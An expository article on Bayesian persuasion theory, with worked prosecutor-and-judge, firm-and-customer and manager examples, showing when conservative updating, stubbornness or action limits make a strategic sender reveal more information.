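# When a receiver's biases protect against a strategic persuader

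## How a committed sender persuades, and what counts as protection

Bayesian persuasion is a branch of economic theory that studies influence through information. A sender decides what a receiver will learn before she makes a choice that matters to both of them. He can choose which facts come to light and how clearly, but he cannot pay her, threaten her or forge results. A prosecutor who decides which forensic tests to order is in this position, as is a drug company designing a trial or a school setting its grading scale. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the standard model, and its central finding was that such a sender can often steer even a receiver who reasons perfectly and knows exactly what he is trying to do.

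Perfect reasoning offers little defence against a committed sender, but several later results suggest that imperfect reasoning can offer more. A receiver who gives evidence too little weight, resists being moved or distrusts what she hears can make better decisions than a flawless reasoner, because the sender has to tell her more before she will act as he wants. Whether she does depends on the trait, the situation and what she is compared with, and it is easy to choose the wrong comparison.

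### The model

The state of the world, such as whether a defendant is guilty, is unknown. Sender and receiver start with the same prior, the probability of each state before any message. The sender then announces a signaling scheme, a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state. He commits to this rule, meaning that he fixes it before the state is known and must follow it afterwards, and the receiver knows this. When a message arrives, the receiver uses Bayes' rule to find the correct probability of each state given that message (the Bayesian posterior) and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. By assumption, she breaks ties in the sender's favor. A receiver who holds the correct prior, updates by Bayes' rule and believes the commitment is a Bayesian receiver.

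The prosecutor's report of guilt carries weight only because he committed to how he would report before learning the truth. If he could choose his message afterwards, he would report strong evidence of guilt against everyone, the judge would expect this, and she would learn nothing from his reports. Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that commitment is a strong assumption, but they list settings where it is a fair approximation. In *Brady v. Maryland* the US Supreme Court held that a prosecutor who fails to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused violates due process, and prosecutors already have reason to disclose unfavourable evidence. Major medical journals accept a randomized trial only if its designers registered it before enrolling any subjects. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender facing a Bayesian receiver gains at least as much in this model as in any other form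 of communication with the same preferences, so the model gives an upper limit on what he can achieve against her.

The only constraint Bayes' rule puts on the sender is that the posteriors his messages produce, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to the prior. A test that sometimes raises the judge's suspicion must therefore lower it at other times, and no scheme can raise it on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors that meets this condition "Bayes plausible". They also prove the converse, that for any Bayes-plausible distribution, some signaling scheme produces it. In each state, that scheme sends a given message with probability equal to the posterior probability of the state after that message, times the overall probability of the message, divided by the prior probability of the state. The sender can therefore plan by choosing which beliefs he wants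 the receiver to hold, and how often, before he considers which tests or witnesses to use.

### The judge and the prosecutor

The running example is the one Kamenica and Gentzkow use to introduce the model. A judge must convict or acquit a defendant. She gets a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The prior probability of guilt is 0.30. She does at least as well by convicting as by acquitting once her belief in guilt reaches 0.50, so 0.50 is her action threshold. The prosecutor gets 1 for any conviction and 0 for an acquittal.

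With no message, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. If the prosecutor ran an investigation that always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants and never make a mistake. The prosecutor's best scheme doubles the conviction rate to 60%, using two reports, "guilty" and "innocent". A guilty defendant always gets a "guilty" report, while an innocent defendant gets an "innocent" report with probability 4/7 and a "guilty" report with probability 3/7.

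In a hundred cases, all 30 guilty defendants get a "guilty" report, and so do 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A judge who sees "guilty" knows that half of the 60 defendants with that report are guilty, so her posterior is 0.50 and she convicts. A judge who sees "innocent" knows the defendant is innocent, because no guilty defendant gets that report. The posterior is therefore 0.50 with probability 0.60 and 0 with probability 0.40, which averages to the prior of 0.30, as it must.

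| Per 100 defendants | Convicted | Guilty but acquitted | Innocent but convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's best scheme | 60 | 0 | 30 | 70 |

The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent, yet she convicts 60% of all defendants. Each conviction is a defensible decision given what she has seen, so she is not being fooled.

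No scheme can push the conviction rate above 60%. The judge convicts only when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so at least half of those she convicts must be guilty. Only 30 in every hundred defendants are guilty, so she can convict at most 60. A geometric argument gives the same answer and carries over to harder problems. On a graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief in guilt, the payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.50 and 1 for beliefs of 0.50 or more. With two messages, he can produce any two beliefs on either side of the prior, 0.30, and his expected payoff is the height at 0.30 of the straight line joining the two corresponding points on the graph. The line that is highest at 0.30 runs from belief 0, where he gets 0, to belief 0.50, where he gets 1. Its height there is 0.60.

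### Why the judge gains nothing

The prosecutor's scheme gives the judge a lot of information. She now acquits 40 innocent defendants, certain that they are innocent, and convicts all 30 guilty ones. Yet she still gets only 70 verdicts in 100 right, the same as with no information, because she now wrongly convicts 30 innocent defendants instead of wrongly acquitting the 30 guilty ones.

The judge gains nothing from the reports because the prosecutor designs them to leave her exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting after a "guilty" report. If she strictly preferred to convict, he could add a few more innocent defendants to the "guilty" group and she would still convict, so he would win more cases. Once she is indifferent, acquitting serves her at least as well as convicting after either report. She would therefore do equally well by acquitting everyone, as she would have done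 without him, so all the value of the information goes to the prosecutor.

A receiver's target posterior is the lowest Bayesian posterior at which she takes the sender's preferred action. For the Bayesian judge, it is her threshold of 0.50. If something forced the prosecutor to reach a higher target, t, his "guilty" report would cover 0.30/t of all defendants, and the judge would be right with probability 1.3 − 0.3/t. That probability is 0.70 at a target of 0.50. At 0.75, convictions fall to 40 in a hundred, of which 10 are wrong, and the judge is right 90% of the time. At 1, the prosecutor has to disclose everything. As the target rises, the prosecutor wins fewer convictions and the judge reaches more correct verdicts. A judge who underweights evidence has a higher target posterior than a Bayesian judge, so her error can help her.

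Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same pattern in a market. A firm decides how much customers can learn from a trial version or test drive before buying. It does best by letting some customers learn that the product is not for them, which leaves the rest just willing to buy and gives the firm all the consumer surplus.

This does not hold in every persuasion problem. With more than two actions, the sender may leave the receiver indifferent between two actions that are both better for her than her default. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, construct a three-action problem in which this happens, and a Bayesian receiver facing the sender's best scheme earns 0.3 on average, compared with 0 without messages. Sometimes the sender also prefers to disclose everything. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example, a lobbyist commissions a fully revealing study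 if his ideal policy follows the facts closely enough, and no study if it hardly follows them. When the sender already discloses everything, the receiver's biases cannot get her any more information.

### Protected compared with what?

Saying that a bias "protects" a receiver means comparing two situations, and the literature uses three different comparisons. The same bias can count as protective under one comparison but not under another.

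The Bayesian comparison pairs the biased receiver with a Bayesian one who has the same prior and payoffs, and lets the sender design his best scheme against each. The bias protects her if she does better than the Bayesian. Protection in this sense is surprising, and it matters most here. The judge is protected if her expected payoff exceeds 0.70.

The no-message comparison sets a biased receiver's payoff when she hears from the sender against her payoff when she hears nothing. A Bayesian receiver can never lose by this test, since she can always disregard the message and take her default action. A biased receiver can lose, because she may not realise when she ought to disregard a message. Pan and colleagues prove that no scheme leaves a receiver below her no-message payoff if she under-reacts to evidence in a simple proportional way. This does not show that she does better than a Bayesian.

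In the judge example, the two tests have the same benchmark, because a Bayesian judge facing the prosecutor and a judge who hears nothing both score 0.70. The benchmarks differ in the three-action problem, where a receiver who gives evidence a third of its proper weight, and faces a sender who knows this, earns 0.25. That is more than she would earn with no messages but less than the 0.3 a Bayesian would earn, so whether her bias counts as harmful depends on the test.

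The known-bias comparison holds the receiver fixed and varies what the sender knows. In one case he designs his scheme around her actual bias, and in the other he wrongly takes her for a Bayesian. This tests whether she gains from keeping her bias hidden, rather than whether she gains from having it. Pan and colleagues show by example that she may or may not gain from the secrecy.

A receiver can frustrate the sender without protecting herself. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) extends the standard model to a wide class of updating errors and identifies the receiver who never updates as the worst one for the sender. If the judge is such a receiver, the prosecutor's conviction rate drops from 60% to zero. But she acquits everyone, so she is right 70% of the time, no more often than the Bayesian judge he manipulates. The paper's opposite extreme is the totally gullible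 receiver, who adopts whatever belief a message suggests without asking how the message came about. The prosecutor would tell such a judge that every defendant is guilty, and she would be right 30% of the time, far below the 70% she would manage alone. Some departures from Bayes' rule therefore hurt the receiver badly, and irrationality does not in itself protect her.

### Whose probabilities to use

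All of these comparisons need a measure of how well the receiver does. One can compute a biased receiver's expected payoff using either the distorted beliefs she acts on or the correct probabilities. For a Bayesian, the two measures are the same. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) sets out this choice and calls evaluation by correct beliefs "paternalistic".

One of his examples shows how far the two can diverge. The state is good or bad with equal probability. Acting yields 20 in the good state and −30 in the bad one, and not acting yields 0, so acting is worthwhile only if the good state has a probability of at least 0.60. After a favourable message, the Bayesian probability of the good state is 9/16, or about 0.56, so a Bayesian would not act. A receiver who over-reacts to the message puts the probability at 5/8, which is above 0.60, and acts. She expects to gain 1.25,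 but her expected payoff under the correct probabilities is −1.875. The favourable message arrives eight times in nine, so the information lowers her average payoff by about 1.67 compared with having none, though she believes that it helped.

The same holds for any numbers. As Whitmeyer explains, a receiver abandons her default action after a message because the new action looks better at her new belief. Anyone who evaluates her choice by that same belief must agree with her. On this measure, every receiver passes the no-message comparison, including the gullible judge who convicts everyone, so passing it is no evidence of protection.

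What follows therefore uses the true payoff, which is the receiver's expected payoff computed with correct probabilities and averaged over all the messages she might see. For the judge, this is the share of verdicts that are correct. de Clippel and Zhang likewise assess a consumer's welfare "in actual terms", and *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026), which examines when more information is worth more to a non-Bayesian, treats this paternalistic measure as the natural one. The measure corrects the receiver's probabilities but keeps her payoffs, so an analyst who uses it does not overrule her view of what she wants, as the word "paternalistic" might suggest. A judge who imprisons an innocent man has made a mistake by her own standards, however sure she felt. It is harder to settle where the correct probabilities come from. In the model they follow from a shared prior and a public scheme,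 but when the prior itself is in dispute, as it is with a receiver more pessimistic than the sender, someone has to decide whose prior is right, and that decision can determine whether her bias counts as protection.

### Why such a bias might last

Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude by suggesting that if persuasion systematically harms receivers in the real world, limited rationality may be the cause. This doesn't imply that limited rationality systematically harms receivers, a point the economist Joel Sobel made in a 2013 survey on giving and receiving advice, in a passage de Clippel and Zhang quote. Sobel expected research on biases to find new ways for opportunistic senders to escape the averaging constraint and exploit people. But he added that a cognitive bias need not leave the receiver worse off, and that the evolutionary arguments economists use to rule out poor decision-makers would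 presumably not rule out harmless biases. De Clippel and Zhang explored this possibility using the firm and its customer, and found that a customer whose beliefs lean against the product can get a higher true payoff than a Bayesian one, who buys too often.

Survival sets a lower standard than protection, because a bias can persist as long as it does no worse than Bayesian updating. But it has to meet that standard across everything a person faces, and most of what people learn does not come from a strategic persuader. A bias that helps against a prosecutor may hurt when the evidence comes from a thermometer.

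von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024), in *The Perils of Overreaction*, offer a related reason why one kind of error might outlast another. Their adversary does not design information. The receiver sees a signal privately, and a hostile party who knows how she updates then offers her a menu of actions, hoping that she will pick one that hurts her. If she over-reacts to the signal, he can make her expected loss as large as he likes. If she under-reacts, he cannot push her below what she would get by refusing the whole menu. They suggest that this safety helps to explain why under-reaction is the usual error in experiments that spell out the prior and the signal. A Bayesian is just as safe from such an adversary, so the result explains why mistakes might lean towards caution rather than why anyone would do better by making them. For the stronger claim one needs a sender who controls the evidence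 and has to supply more of it to a receiver who is slow to move.

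## Conservative updating: why under-reaction draws out more information

A conservative receiver revises her beliefs in the right direction but not far enough. The psychologist Ward Edwards described the pattern in 1968, and many experiments since have found it. Conservatism is the simplest form of under-reaction, and economists usually model it with a rule that lets them calculate the sender's best response exactly.

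### The rule and the target posterior

The receiver starts at her prior and travels only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior:

distorted belief = (1 − α) × prior + α × Bayesian posterior

The number α measures how responsive the judge is to evidence. At α = 1 she is Bayesian, and at α = 0 she never changes her mind. If α = 0.5, evidence that should raise her belief in guilt from 0.30 to 0.70 raises it only to 0.50.

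The rule can be read as a discount on the source. The receiver acts as if each report had probability 1 − α of being drawn at random from the usual mix of reports, regardless of the case at hand. Pan and colleagues take a similar view when they apply the rule to a merchant who treats fraud warnings from an online marketplace as only partly credible.

She takes the sender's preferred action once her distorted belief reaches her action threshold. Setting the two equal and solving for the Bayesian posterior gives her target posterior:

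target posterior = prior + (threshold − prior) / α

The sender controls the evidence, and therefore the Bayesian posterior, but not how the receiver responds to it. To bring her belief to the threshold, he has to move the Bayesian posterior 1/α times the distance from the prior to the threshold. That is twice the distance for a receiver with α = 0.5 and three times the distance for one with α = 1/3.

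Nothing else about his problem changes. Two reports are still enough for the judge, because merging two reports that each lead her to convict produces a distorted belief between the original two, which is also high enough to convict. In a 2020 working paper, de Clippel and Zhang prove the stronger result that the sender's best schemes against a conservative receiver are exactly his best schemes against a Bayesian receiver with different payoffs. The new payoff from an action in a given state is what that action would be worth at the belief the conservative receiver would hold after conclusive proof of that state.

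For the judge with α = 0.5, conclusive proof of guilt produces a belief in guilt of 0.65, so convicting a guilty defendant counts as a payoff of 0.65 and acquitting him as 0.35. Conclusive proof of innocence produces a belief in guilt of 0.15, so convicting an innocent defendant counts as 0.15 and acquitting him as 0.85. A Bayesian judge with these payoffs would convict at a posterior of 0.70 or more, the same threshold the target formula gives, so the prosecutor can treat the conservative judge as a Bayesian who requires 70% certainty.

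An ordinary Bayesian judge would benefit from committing to a higher standard of proof. If the prosecutor believed that she would acquit anyone whose guilt was less than 70% likely, he would have to run more informative investigations. But he has no reason to believe it, because once a report makes guilt 55% likely, she does better by convicting. The conservative judge keeps to the higher standard because she under-reacts to the evidence, even though her payoffs are the same as the Bayesian judge's.

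### The conservative judge

The table shows how the judge fares against a prosecutor who knows α and chooses the best scheme for it. Her target posterior is 0.30 + 0.20/α.

| Responsiveness α | Target posterior | Convicted per 100 | Innocent but convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bayesian) | 0.50 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 54.5 | 24.5 | 75.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 42.9 | 12.9 | 87.1 |
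| 0.4 | 0.80 | 37.5 | 7.5 | 92.5 |
| 2/7 (about 0.286) | 1.00 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Below 2/7 | Out of reach | 0 | 0 | 70 |

At α = 0.5, the prosecutor still gives every guilty defendant a "guilty" report, but he can give one to only 18% of innocent defendants, compared with 43% when the judge is Bayesian. The judge's true payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.87. As α falls to 2/7, the only convictions the prosecutor loses are those of innocent people, whom the judge now correctly acquits.

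The judge's beliefs are wrong after both reports. After "guilty," she thinks guilt is 50% likely when she should think it 70% likely. After "innocent," she still thinks guilt is 15% likely when she should be certain of innocence. But she reaches the same verdicts she would with correct beliefs. The prosecutor made sure of this, because a "guilty" report that didn't lead to a conviction would be useless to him.

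She would also think the prosecutor's reports were of no use, although they raise her accuracy by 17 percentage points. By her own beliefs, a conviction has a 50% chance of being right and an acquittal an 85% chance. Weighted by how often each occurs, these give 70% correct verdicts, the same as if she had heard nothing. Judging her decisions by her own beliefs would therefore miss the whole gain.

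### Why the protection suddenly disappears

Her accuracy climbs to 100% as α falls to 2/7, then drops back to 70% below that. At α = 2/7, conclusive proof of guilt raises her belief from 0.30 to exactly 0.50. At α = 0.28, it raises her belief only to 0.496, and she acquits. No evidence is stronger than proof, so the prosecutor can't win any case, and his choice of scheme makes no difference to him or to her verdicts. She acquits everyone, including the 30 in a hundred who are guilty.

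So the judge does best when she is barely persuadable, but a slightly more stubborn judge gets no benefit. Pan and colleagues give the lowest workable responsiveness as (threshold − prior)/(1 − prior), so it depends on the case as well as the judge. If only 10% of defendants were guilty, the minimum would be 4/9, or about 0.44. A judge with α = 0.35 would then acquit everyone, although she gets about 96% of verdicts right when 30% of defendants are guilty.

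Some of this drop may come from the linear rule itself, because under it even proof does not fully convince a receiver with α below 1. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, treat this as the key difference between such a receiver and a Bayesian, because she never rules out any state. They also show that a sender who can send several messages in a row may get around it. Other models of under-reaction lack this feature. One is the rule that the economist David Grether proposed in 1980, which de Clippel and Zhang describe as the most common specification of non-Bayesian updating. Under his rule, the receiver can under-react by raising the likelihood ratio of the evidence to a power below 1. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the message is in one state than in the other.

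For the judge, a power of 1/2 happens to give the same target posterior as α = 0.5, namely 0.70, and the same accuracy of 87%. A power of 1/4 gives a target of about 0.93 and an accuracy of nearly 98%. As the power falls further, the target approaches 1 but never passes it, because conclusive evidence has an infinite likelihood ratio and still convinces her. Her accuracy therefore keeps rising toward 100%, and drops only if she ignores evidence altogether.

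Which version is right depends on why she under-reacts. Someone who accepts the evidence but infers too little from it should still accept proof, while someone who doubts the source may not, because she thinks the supposed proof might be worthless. The gain for moderately conservative judges appears under both rules, so it seems fairly robust, but the sudden drop seems specific to receivers who doubt the source. *Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) applies a generalised version of Grether's rule to persuasion and finds that the sender's best scheme depends critically on the curvature of the function that distorts the evidence, while distortion of the prior makes no qualitative difference.

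### The customer who under-reacts to the sales pitch

The judge faces only two possible states. De Clippel and Zhang work out a case with a continuous range of states, where the receiver gradually loses her gains as she becomes too conservative.

A firm wants to sell one unit of a product to a customer. The quality of the match between product and customer, a number between 0 and 1, is what the product would be worth to her. If she does not buy, she gets an outside option of known value. The firm wants the sale whatever the match, and it chooses how much she can find out before deciding. Suppose every quality between 0 and 1 is equally likely and the outside option is worth 0.6. The average quality is 0.5, so without further information she does not buy.

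The customer only cares about expected quality, and the target formula still applies. She buys when the true expected quality, given the firm's message, is at least her target of 0.5 + 0.1/α. The firm does best by telling her whether the quality is above or below a cutoff. The best cutoff is 0.2/α, the lowest at which the average quality above the cutoff reaches her target.

| Responsiveness α | Expected quality needed | Firm's cutoff | Probability of buying | True payoff |
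|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bayesian) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.60 |
| 2/3 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 70% | 0.635 |
| 1/3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 40% | 0.68 |
| 1/4 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.66 |
| 1/5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.60 |

The Bayesian customer buys too often. Half of her purchases are of products with a quality between 0.2 and 0.6, which are worth less to her than the outside option. Her gains from the better products exactly offset these losses, so her payoff is 0.60, the same as with no information from the firm. As α falls, the firm has to stop recommending the worst matches. At α = 1/3, it recommends the product exactly when the quality is above 0.6, which is when she should buy. Her payoff is then 0.68, the most she could get from any information, including a full report on the quality.

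Below α = 1/3, her payoff starts to fall. The firm can still persuade her, but only by restricting its recommendation to excellent matches, so she misses some good ones. At α = 1/4, she passes up every match between 0.6 and 0.8. Her payoff then declines smoothly to 0.60 at α = 1/5, where only a guaranteed perfect match would satisfy her. The judge's payoff doesn't decline gradually like this because her "guilty" group can't get any better once it contains only guilty people, whereas the firm can always make a stronger claim by recommending a smaller group of better matches.

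The most useful degree of bias therefore depends on the problem. For the customer, it is the α at which the quality she demands equals the average quality of all products worth buying. In the example, products above 0.6 average 0.8, and she demands 0.8 when α = 1/3. A customer facing a different price or range of products would need a different α, but the model includes no process that would adjust her bias to match.

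This example also shows that "more information" is a slightly loose description of what the receiver gains. It is accurate for the judge, who could reproduce the reports designed for a Bayesian by adding noise to the ones designed for α = 0.5. But telling the firm's customer whether quality exceeds 0.6 is not a more detailed version of telling her whether it exceeds 0.2, and someone who wanted to avoid only the very worst products would prefer the lower cutoff. The conservative customer gets a recommendation to buy that has a higher cutoff, which is more useful for her purposes.

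de Clippel and Zhang prove that the pattern holds generally in this market when the bias leans against the product. The customer's true payoff rises with the strength of the bias until it reaches the best possible level. It matters that she would not buy by default, because conservatism pulls her back towards not buying. A bias that favours the product has the opposite effect, and she would then do better as a Bayesian.

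### Whether the sender minds

The prosecutor and the firm both lose from the receiver's conservatism. De Clippel and Zhang show that whenever a sender's payoff depends only on what the receiver does, and not on the state, he never does worse against a less conservative receiver, and in some problems he does strictly better.

The reason is that her under-reaction limits the beliefs he can produce. Azrieli and Das show that the distributions of beliefs he can produce are exactly those that meet two conditions. The receiver's distorted beliefs must average to her prior, as a Bayesian's would, and no message can push the probability she gives to any state below 1 − α times its prior probability. (Azrieli and Das use α for the weight on the prior, so their formula looks different.) A judge with α = 0.5 can therefore never put the probability of guilt below 0.15 or the probability of innocence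 below 0.35, so her belief in guilt stays between 0.15 and 0.65. With α = 0.8 it could range from 0.06 to 0.86.

The Bayesian judge's wider range of beliefs includes every belief the conservative judge can reach. Against the judge with α = 0.5, the prosecutor's best scheme produces distorted beliefs of 0.50 and 0.15. He could produce the same two beliefs equally often in a Bayesian judge by giving her weaker evidence, and she would convict just as many people. So he can always do at least as well against the Bayesian. In this case he can do better by using the belief of 0, which the conservative judge never reaches.

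The argument fails if the sender cares about the state. When the conservative judge believes guilt is 50% likely, the actual probability is 70%, whereas a Bayesian judge who holds the same belief is correct. The prosecutor can get the same conviction rate from the Bayesian judge by giving weaker evidence, but more of the people convicted will be innocent. A prosecutor who disliked convicting the innocent might therefore prefer the conservative judge.

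de Clippel and Zhang give an example in which exactly this kind of sender gains. A manager must decide whether to start a new venture and whether to put Abe or Bob in charge. The venture is equally likely to turn out well or badly. With Abe in charge, a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one −2, both to him and to the manager. With Bob in charge, the manager's gains and losses are larger. She starts the venture with Abe if she thinks success at least 2/3 likely, and she switches to Bob if she thinks it more than 4/5 likely. Abe gets nothing unless she picks him, and he is the one who gathers the information.

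Without Bob, Abe would tell the manager everything, since they want the same thing. With Bob present, good news can hurt Abe. If the manager is Bayesian, Abe designs his research so that a favourable report makes success exactly 4/5 likely, mixing in some bad prospects to keep her from becoming too confident. A favourable report arrives with probability 5/8 and is worth 4/5 − 2 × 1/5 = 2/5 on average, so his expected payoff is 1/4.

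If the manager is slightly conservative, with α = 0.9, she switches to Bob only when the Bayesian posterior exceeds 0.5 + 0.3/0.9 = 5/6, so Abe can be more candid without losing the job. He sends a favourable report with probability 3/5, after which the probability of success is 5/6, and his payoff rises to 3/10. The manager gains just as much, because her payoff equals his whenever she chooses him, and both get nothing when the venture does not go ahead.

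A more conservative manager would help them both further. Carrying the same calculation on to α = 0.6, the point at which she switches to Bob reaches 1. Abe can then tell her everything, and each of them gets 1/2. (She would do better still with full information and a Bayesian mind, since she would put Bob in charge whenever success was certain, but Abe would never give a Bayesian manager full information.)

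The same formula applies to the judge and the manager, but they benefit from conservatism for different reasons. Conservatism moves every threshold away from the prior, so the prosecutor has to give the judge stronger evidence. Abe may give the manager stronger evidence because she is less likely to react to it in a way that hurts him. Both receivers end up better informed, but only the prosecutor is worse off as a result.

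Because of cases like Abe's, there is no general answer to whether senders prefer rational receivers. De Clippel and Zhang study a large class of updating rules that includes Bayes' rule and every degree of conservatism above α = 0. They prove that when the sender's preferences are unrestricted, any two different rules in this class are incomparable, meaning that for each rule there is some problem in which the sender would rather face a receiver who uses it than one who uses the other.

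### Why messages never leave her worse off than silence

De Clippel and Zhang (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2022) ask when persuasion harms the receiver. Pan and colleagues prove that it never leaves a receiver who follows the linear conservative rule worse off than hearing nothing, whether or not the sender designed his scheme with her bias in mind.

The proof needs only a little algebra. Suppose that after some message the receiver gives up her default action for another one. Let A(b) be the advantage of the new action over the default, meaning the difference in expected payoff when the probabilities are given by the belief b. Expected payoffs are weighted averages with probabilities as the weights, so A changes along a straight line as the belief moves from one point to another. Her distorted belief is a weighted average of her prior and the Bayesian posterior, which gives

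A(distorted belief) = (1 − α) × A(prior) + α × A(Bayesian posterior)

and therefore

A(Bayesian posterior) = [A(distorted belief) − (1 − α) × A(prior)] / α.

She chose the new action at her distorted belief, so A(distorted belief) is at least zero. The default was her best choice at the prior, so A(prior) is at most zero. Both terms in the brackets therefore push the right-hand side up, and A(Bayesian posterior) is at least zero. So whenever she abandons her default, the new action is at least as good under the correct probabilities. If she keeps it, she gets her default payoff. Averaged over all messages, her payoff is at least what it would have been without them.

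The proof relies on the distorted belief lying between the prior and the correct belief. So if the evidence is enough to change the receiver's action, the correct belief supports the change at least as strongly as her distorted one does. For someone who over-reacts, the correct belief lies between the prior and the distorted one, so she may change her action when the evidence doesn't justify it. Whitmeyer credits the general result, that information cannot hurt people who under-react in this way, to Morris and Shin (1997) and Braghieri (2023).

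The guarantee only covers having some information rather than none. More information can still leave the receiver worse off than less, as in an example from Whitmeyer. The decision is the same as in his over-reaction example, but with α = 0.5. Acting pays 20 in the good state and −30 in the bad one, so it is worthwhile once the good state is at least 60% likely. One source reveals either that the state is certainly bad or that the good state has probability 3/4. In the second case her distorted belief is 5/8, so she acts. Her average payoff from this source is 5. A more informative source splits the favourable message in two, so that the good state has probability 5/8 or 7/8. She should act on both messages, but after the weaker one her belief is only 9/16 and she does nothing. Her average payoff falls to about 4.6.

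The extra detail hurts the judge because the source has no stake in whether she acts on it. A prosecutor or a firm would never send a favourable message that falls just short of her target, because that would waste good evidence. Under-reaction therefore does not harm her under the prosecutor's best scheme, but it makes her miss opportunities when the source is indifferent.

### When the guarantee is enough

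In problems where a Bayesian gains nothing from the sender, the guarantee also implies that a conservative receiver does at least as well as a Bayesian at every value of α. This applies to both the judge and the customer. Even when they are too stubborn to persuade, they get 0.70 and 0.60, the same as their Bayesian counterparts.

If the Bayesian receiver does gain something, conservatism puts that gain at risk, as in the three-action problem from Pan and colleagues. The good state has a probability of 0.1. The receiver's default action pays her 0. A moderate action pays 4 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, and a bold action pays 54 in the good state and −51 in the bad one. As a Bayesian, she would take the moderate action once her belief in the good state reached 0.2 and the bold action once it reached 0.5. The sender gets 2 from the moderate action and 10 from the bold one, so he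 aims for the bold one if he can.

Pan and colleagues use the problem to study what the sender knows, but one can also run α through its whole range and see what happens to her:

| Responsiveness α | Best action the sender can induce | Bayesian posterior needed | True payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bayesian) | Bold | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | Bold | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| 4/9 (about 0.44) | Bold | 1.00 | 5.40 |
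| 1/3 | Moderate | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 1/5 | Moderate | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 1/9 (about 0.11) | Moderate | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Below 1/9 | None | Out of reach | 0 |

A mildly conservative receiver does much better than a Bayesian, because the sender has to make a much stronger case for the bold action. Just below α = 4/9, the sender can no longer induce the bold action, so he induces the moderate one, which takes much weaker evidence. The receiver's payoff falls from 5.4 to about 0.2, less than the 0.3 a Bayesian would earn. It then recovers slowly as α falls further and the moderate action becomes harder to induce. It passes 0.3 again at α = 1/4, and drops to zero once the sender can't induce the moderate action either.

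The sudden drop in the judge's accuracy is the simplest case of this. Each action the sender might aim for has its own target posterior and a lowest α at which he can still induce it. Conservatism helps the receiver as long as it makes the sender provide more information to induce the same action, but it can hurt her when he switches to an action that requires less evidence.

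## Stubbornness and deliberate resistance

Conservatism helps the judge by raising the Bayesian posterior she needs before she will convict. Other kinds of stubbornness also hinder the prosecutor. The judge might never change her mind. She might face a limit on how often she can convict, whatever the evidence. Or she might commit herself before the prosecutor starts work, by lowering her own payoff from convicting or by adopting a fixed rule. People would ordinarily call all of these stubbornness, but they affect her payoff very differently.

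### Never changing her mind

A judge who never updates (α = 0) denies the prosecutor every conviction but gets only 70% of verdicts right, the same as if he had said nothing. Any receiver can do the same by ignoring the sender. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, treat this option as her fallback in a negotiation, because it returns both of them to the payoffs they would get without information.

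The judge gains nothing by ignoring the prosecutor, but she might gain by threatening to ignore him. Suppose she announces that she will acquit everyone unless he commits to a fully revealing investigation. If he believes her, he expects 30 convictions per hundred defendants if he complies and none if he refuses, so he complies and she gets every verdict right.

The prosecutor can defeat the judge's threat not to listen by making a small change to his reports. His usual scheme leaves her indifferent between listening and refusing, so she could carry out the threat against it without getting fewer verdicts right. But if he makes his "guilty" reports slightly more reliable, so that 51% of the defendants they cover are guilty, she gets 71.2% of verdicts right by listening and 70% by refusing. A judge who only wants correct verdicts will therefore listen.

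Lin and colleagues conclude that the sender's power in the standard model comes partly from committing first, as well as from controlling the information. A receiver who could commit first would have that power herself. They tested this on language models told to act as rational, self-interested players in a long-running persuasion game worth at most 0.67 to either side. With OpenAI's o3, the player who made the final proposal earned 0.66 on average when the same side always proposed, and 0.49 when the sides took turns. The experiment checks the theory's logic more than it provides evidence about how people behave.

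### A limit on how often she can act

*On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (Su, Kempe and Subramanian, 2021) opens with an example about a hiring committee. Bob has written glowing letters for two of his students, and Alice asks him which is stronger. He says they are hard to compare and that she should interview both. When she replies that she can invite only one, he admits that Carol is a bit stronger.

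In Su and colleagues' model, the receiver wants her action to match the state, but she faces a minimum and a maximum on how often she can take each action. Both sides know these limits, which are loose enough that she could always match the state if she knew it. The sender may want the same action in every state, but whichever action she takes, he prefers that it match the state. For example, Bob wants both students interviewed, but if only one can be, he prefers the stronger. Su and colleagues call this partial alignment, and they prove that with two states and two actions, tighter limits never leave the receiver worse off.

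Suppose the judge can convict at most 45 of every 100 defendants, 30 of whom are guilty, and the prosecutor slightly prefers convicting the guilty to convicting the innocent. If he keeps his old scheme, he reports "guilty" for 60 defendants, half of them guilty, and she has to pick 45 of the 60 at random. He gets 45 convictions, but some are of innocent people while guilty ones go free. He does better by reporting "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and only 15 innocent ones. The judge then convicts all 45, and 85% of her verdicts are correct. If she could convict at most 30, he would report "guilty" only for the guilty defendants, and all her verdicts would be correct.

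The proof uses the same swap. If a scheme leads the judge to convict some innocent defendants and acquit some guilty ones, the sender can replace convicted innocent defendants with an equal number of acquitted guilty ones. The number of convictions stays the same, and under partial alignment he loses nothing. So he puts every guilty defendant in the "guilty" group first, and a lower ceiling removes only innocent people from it.

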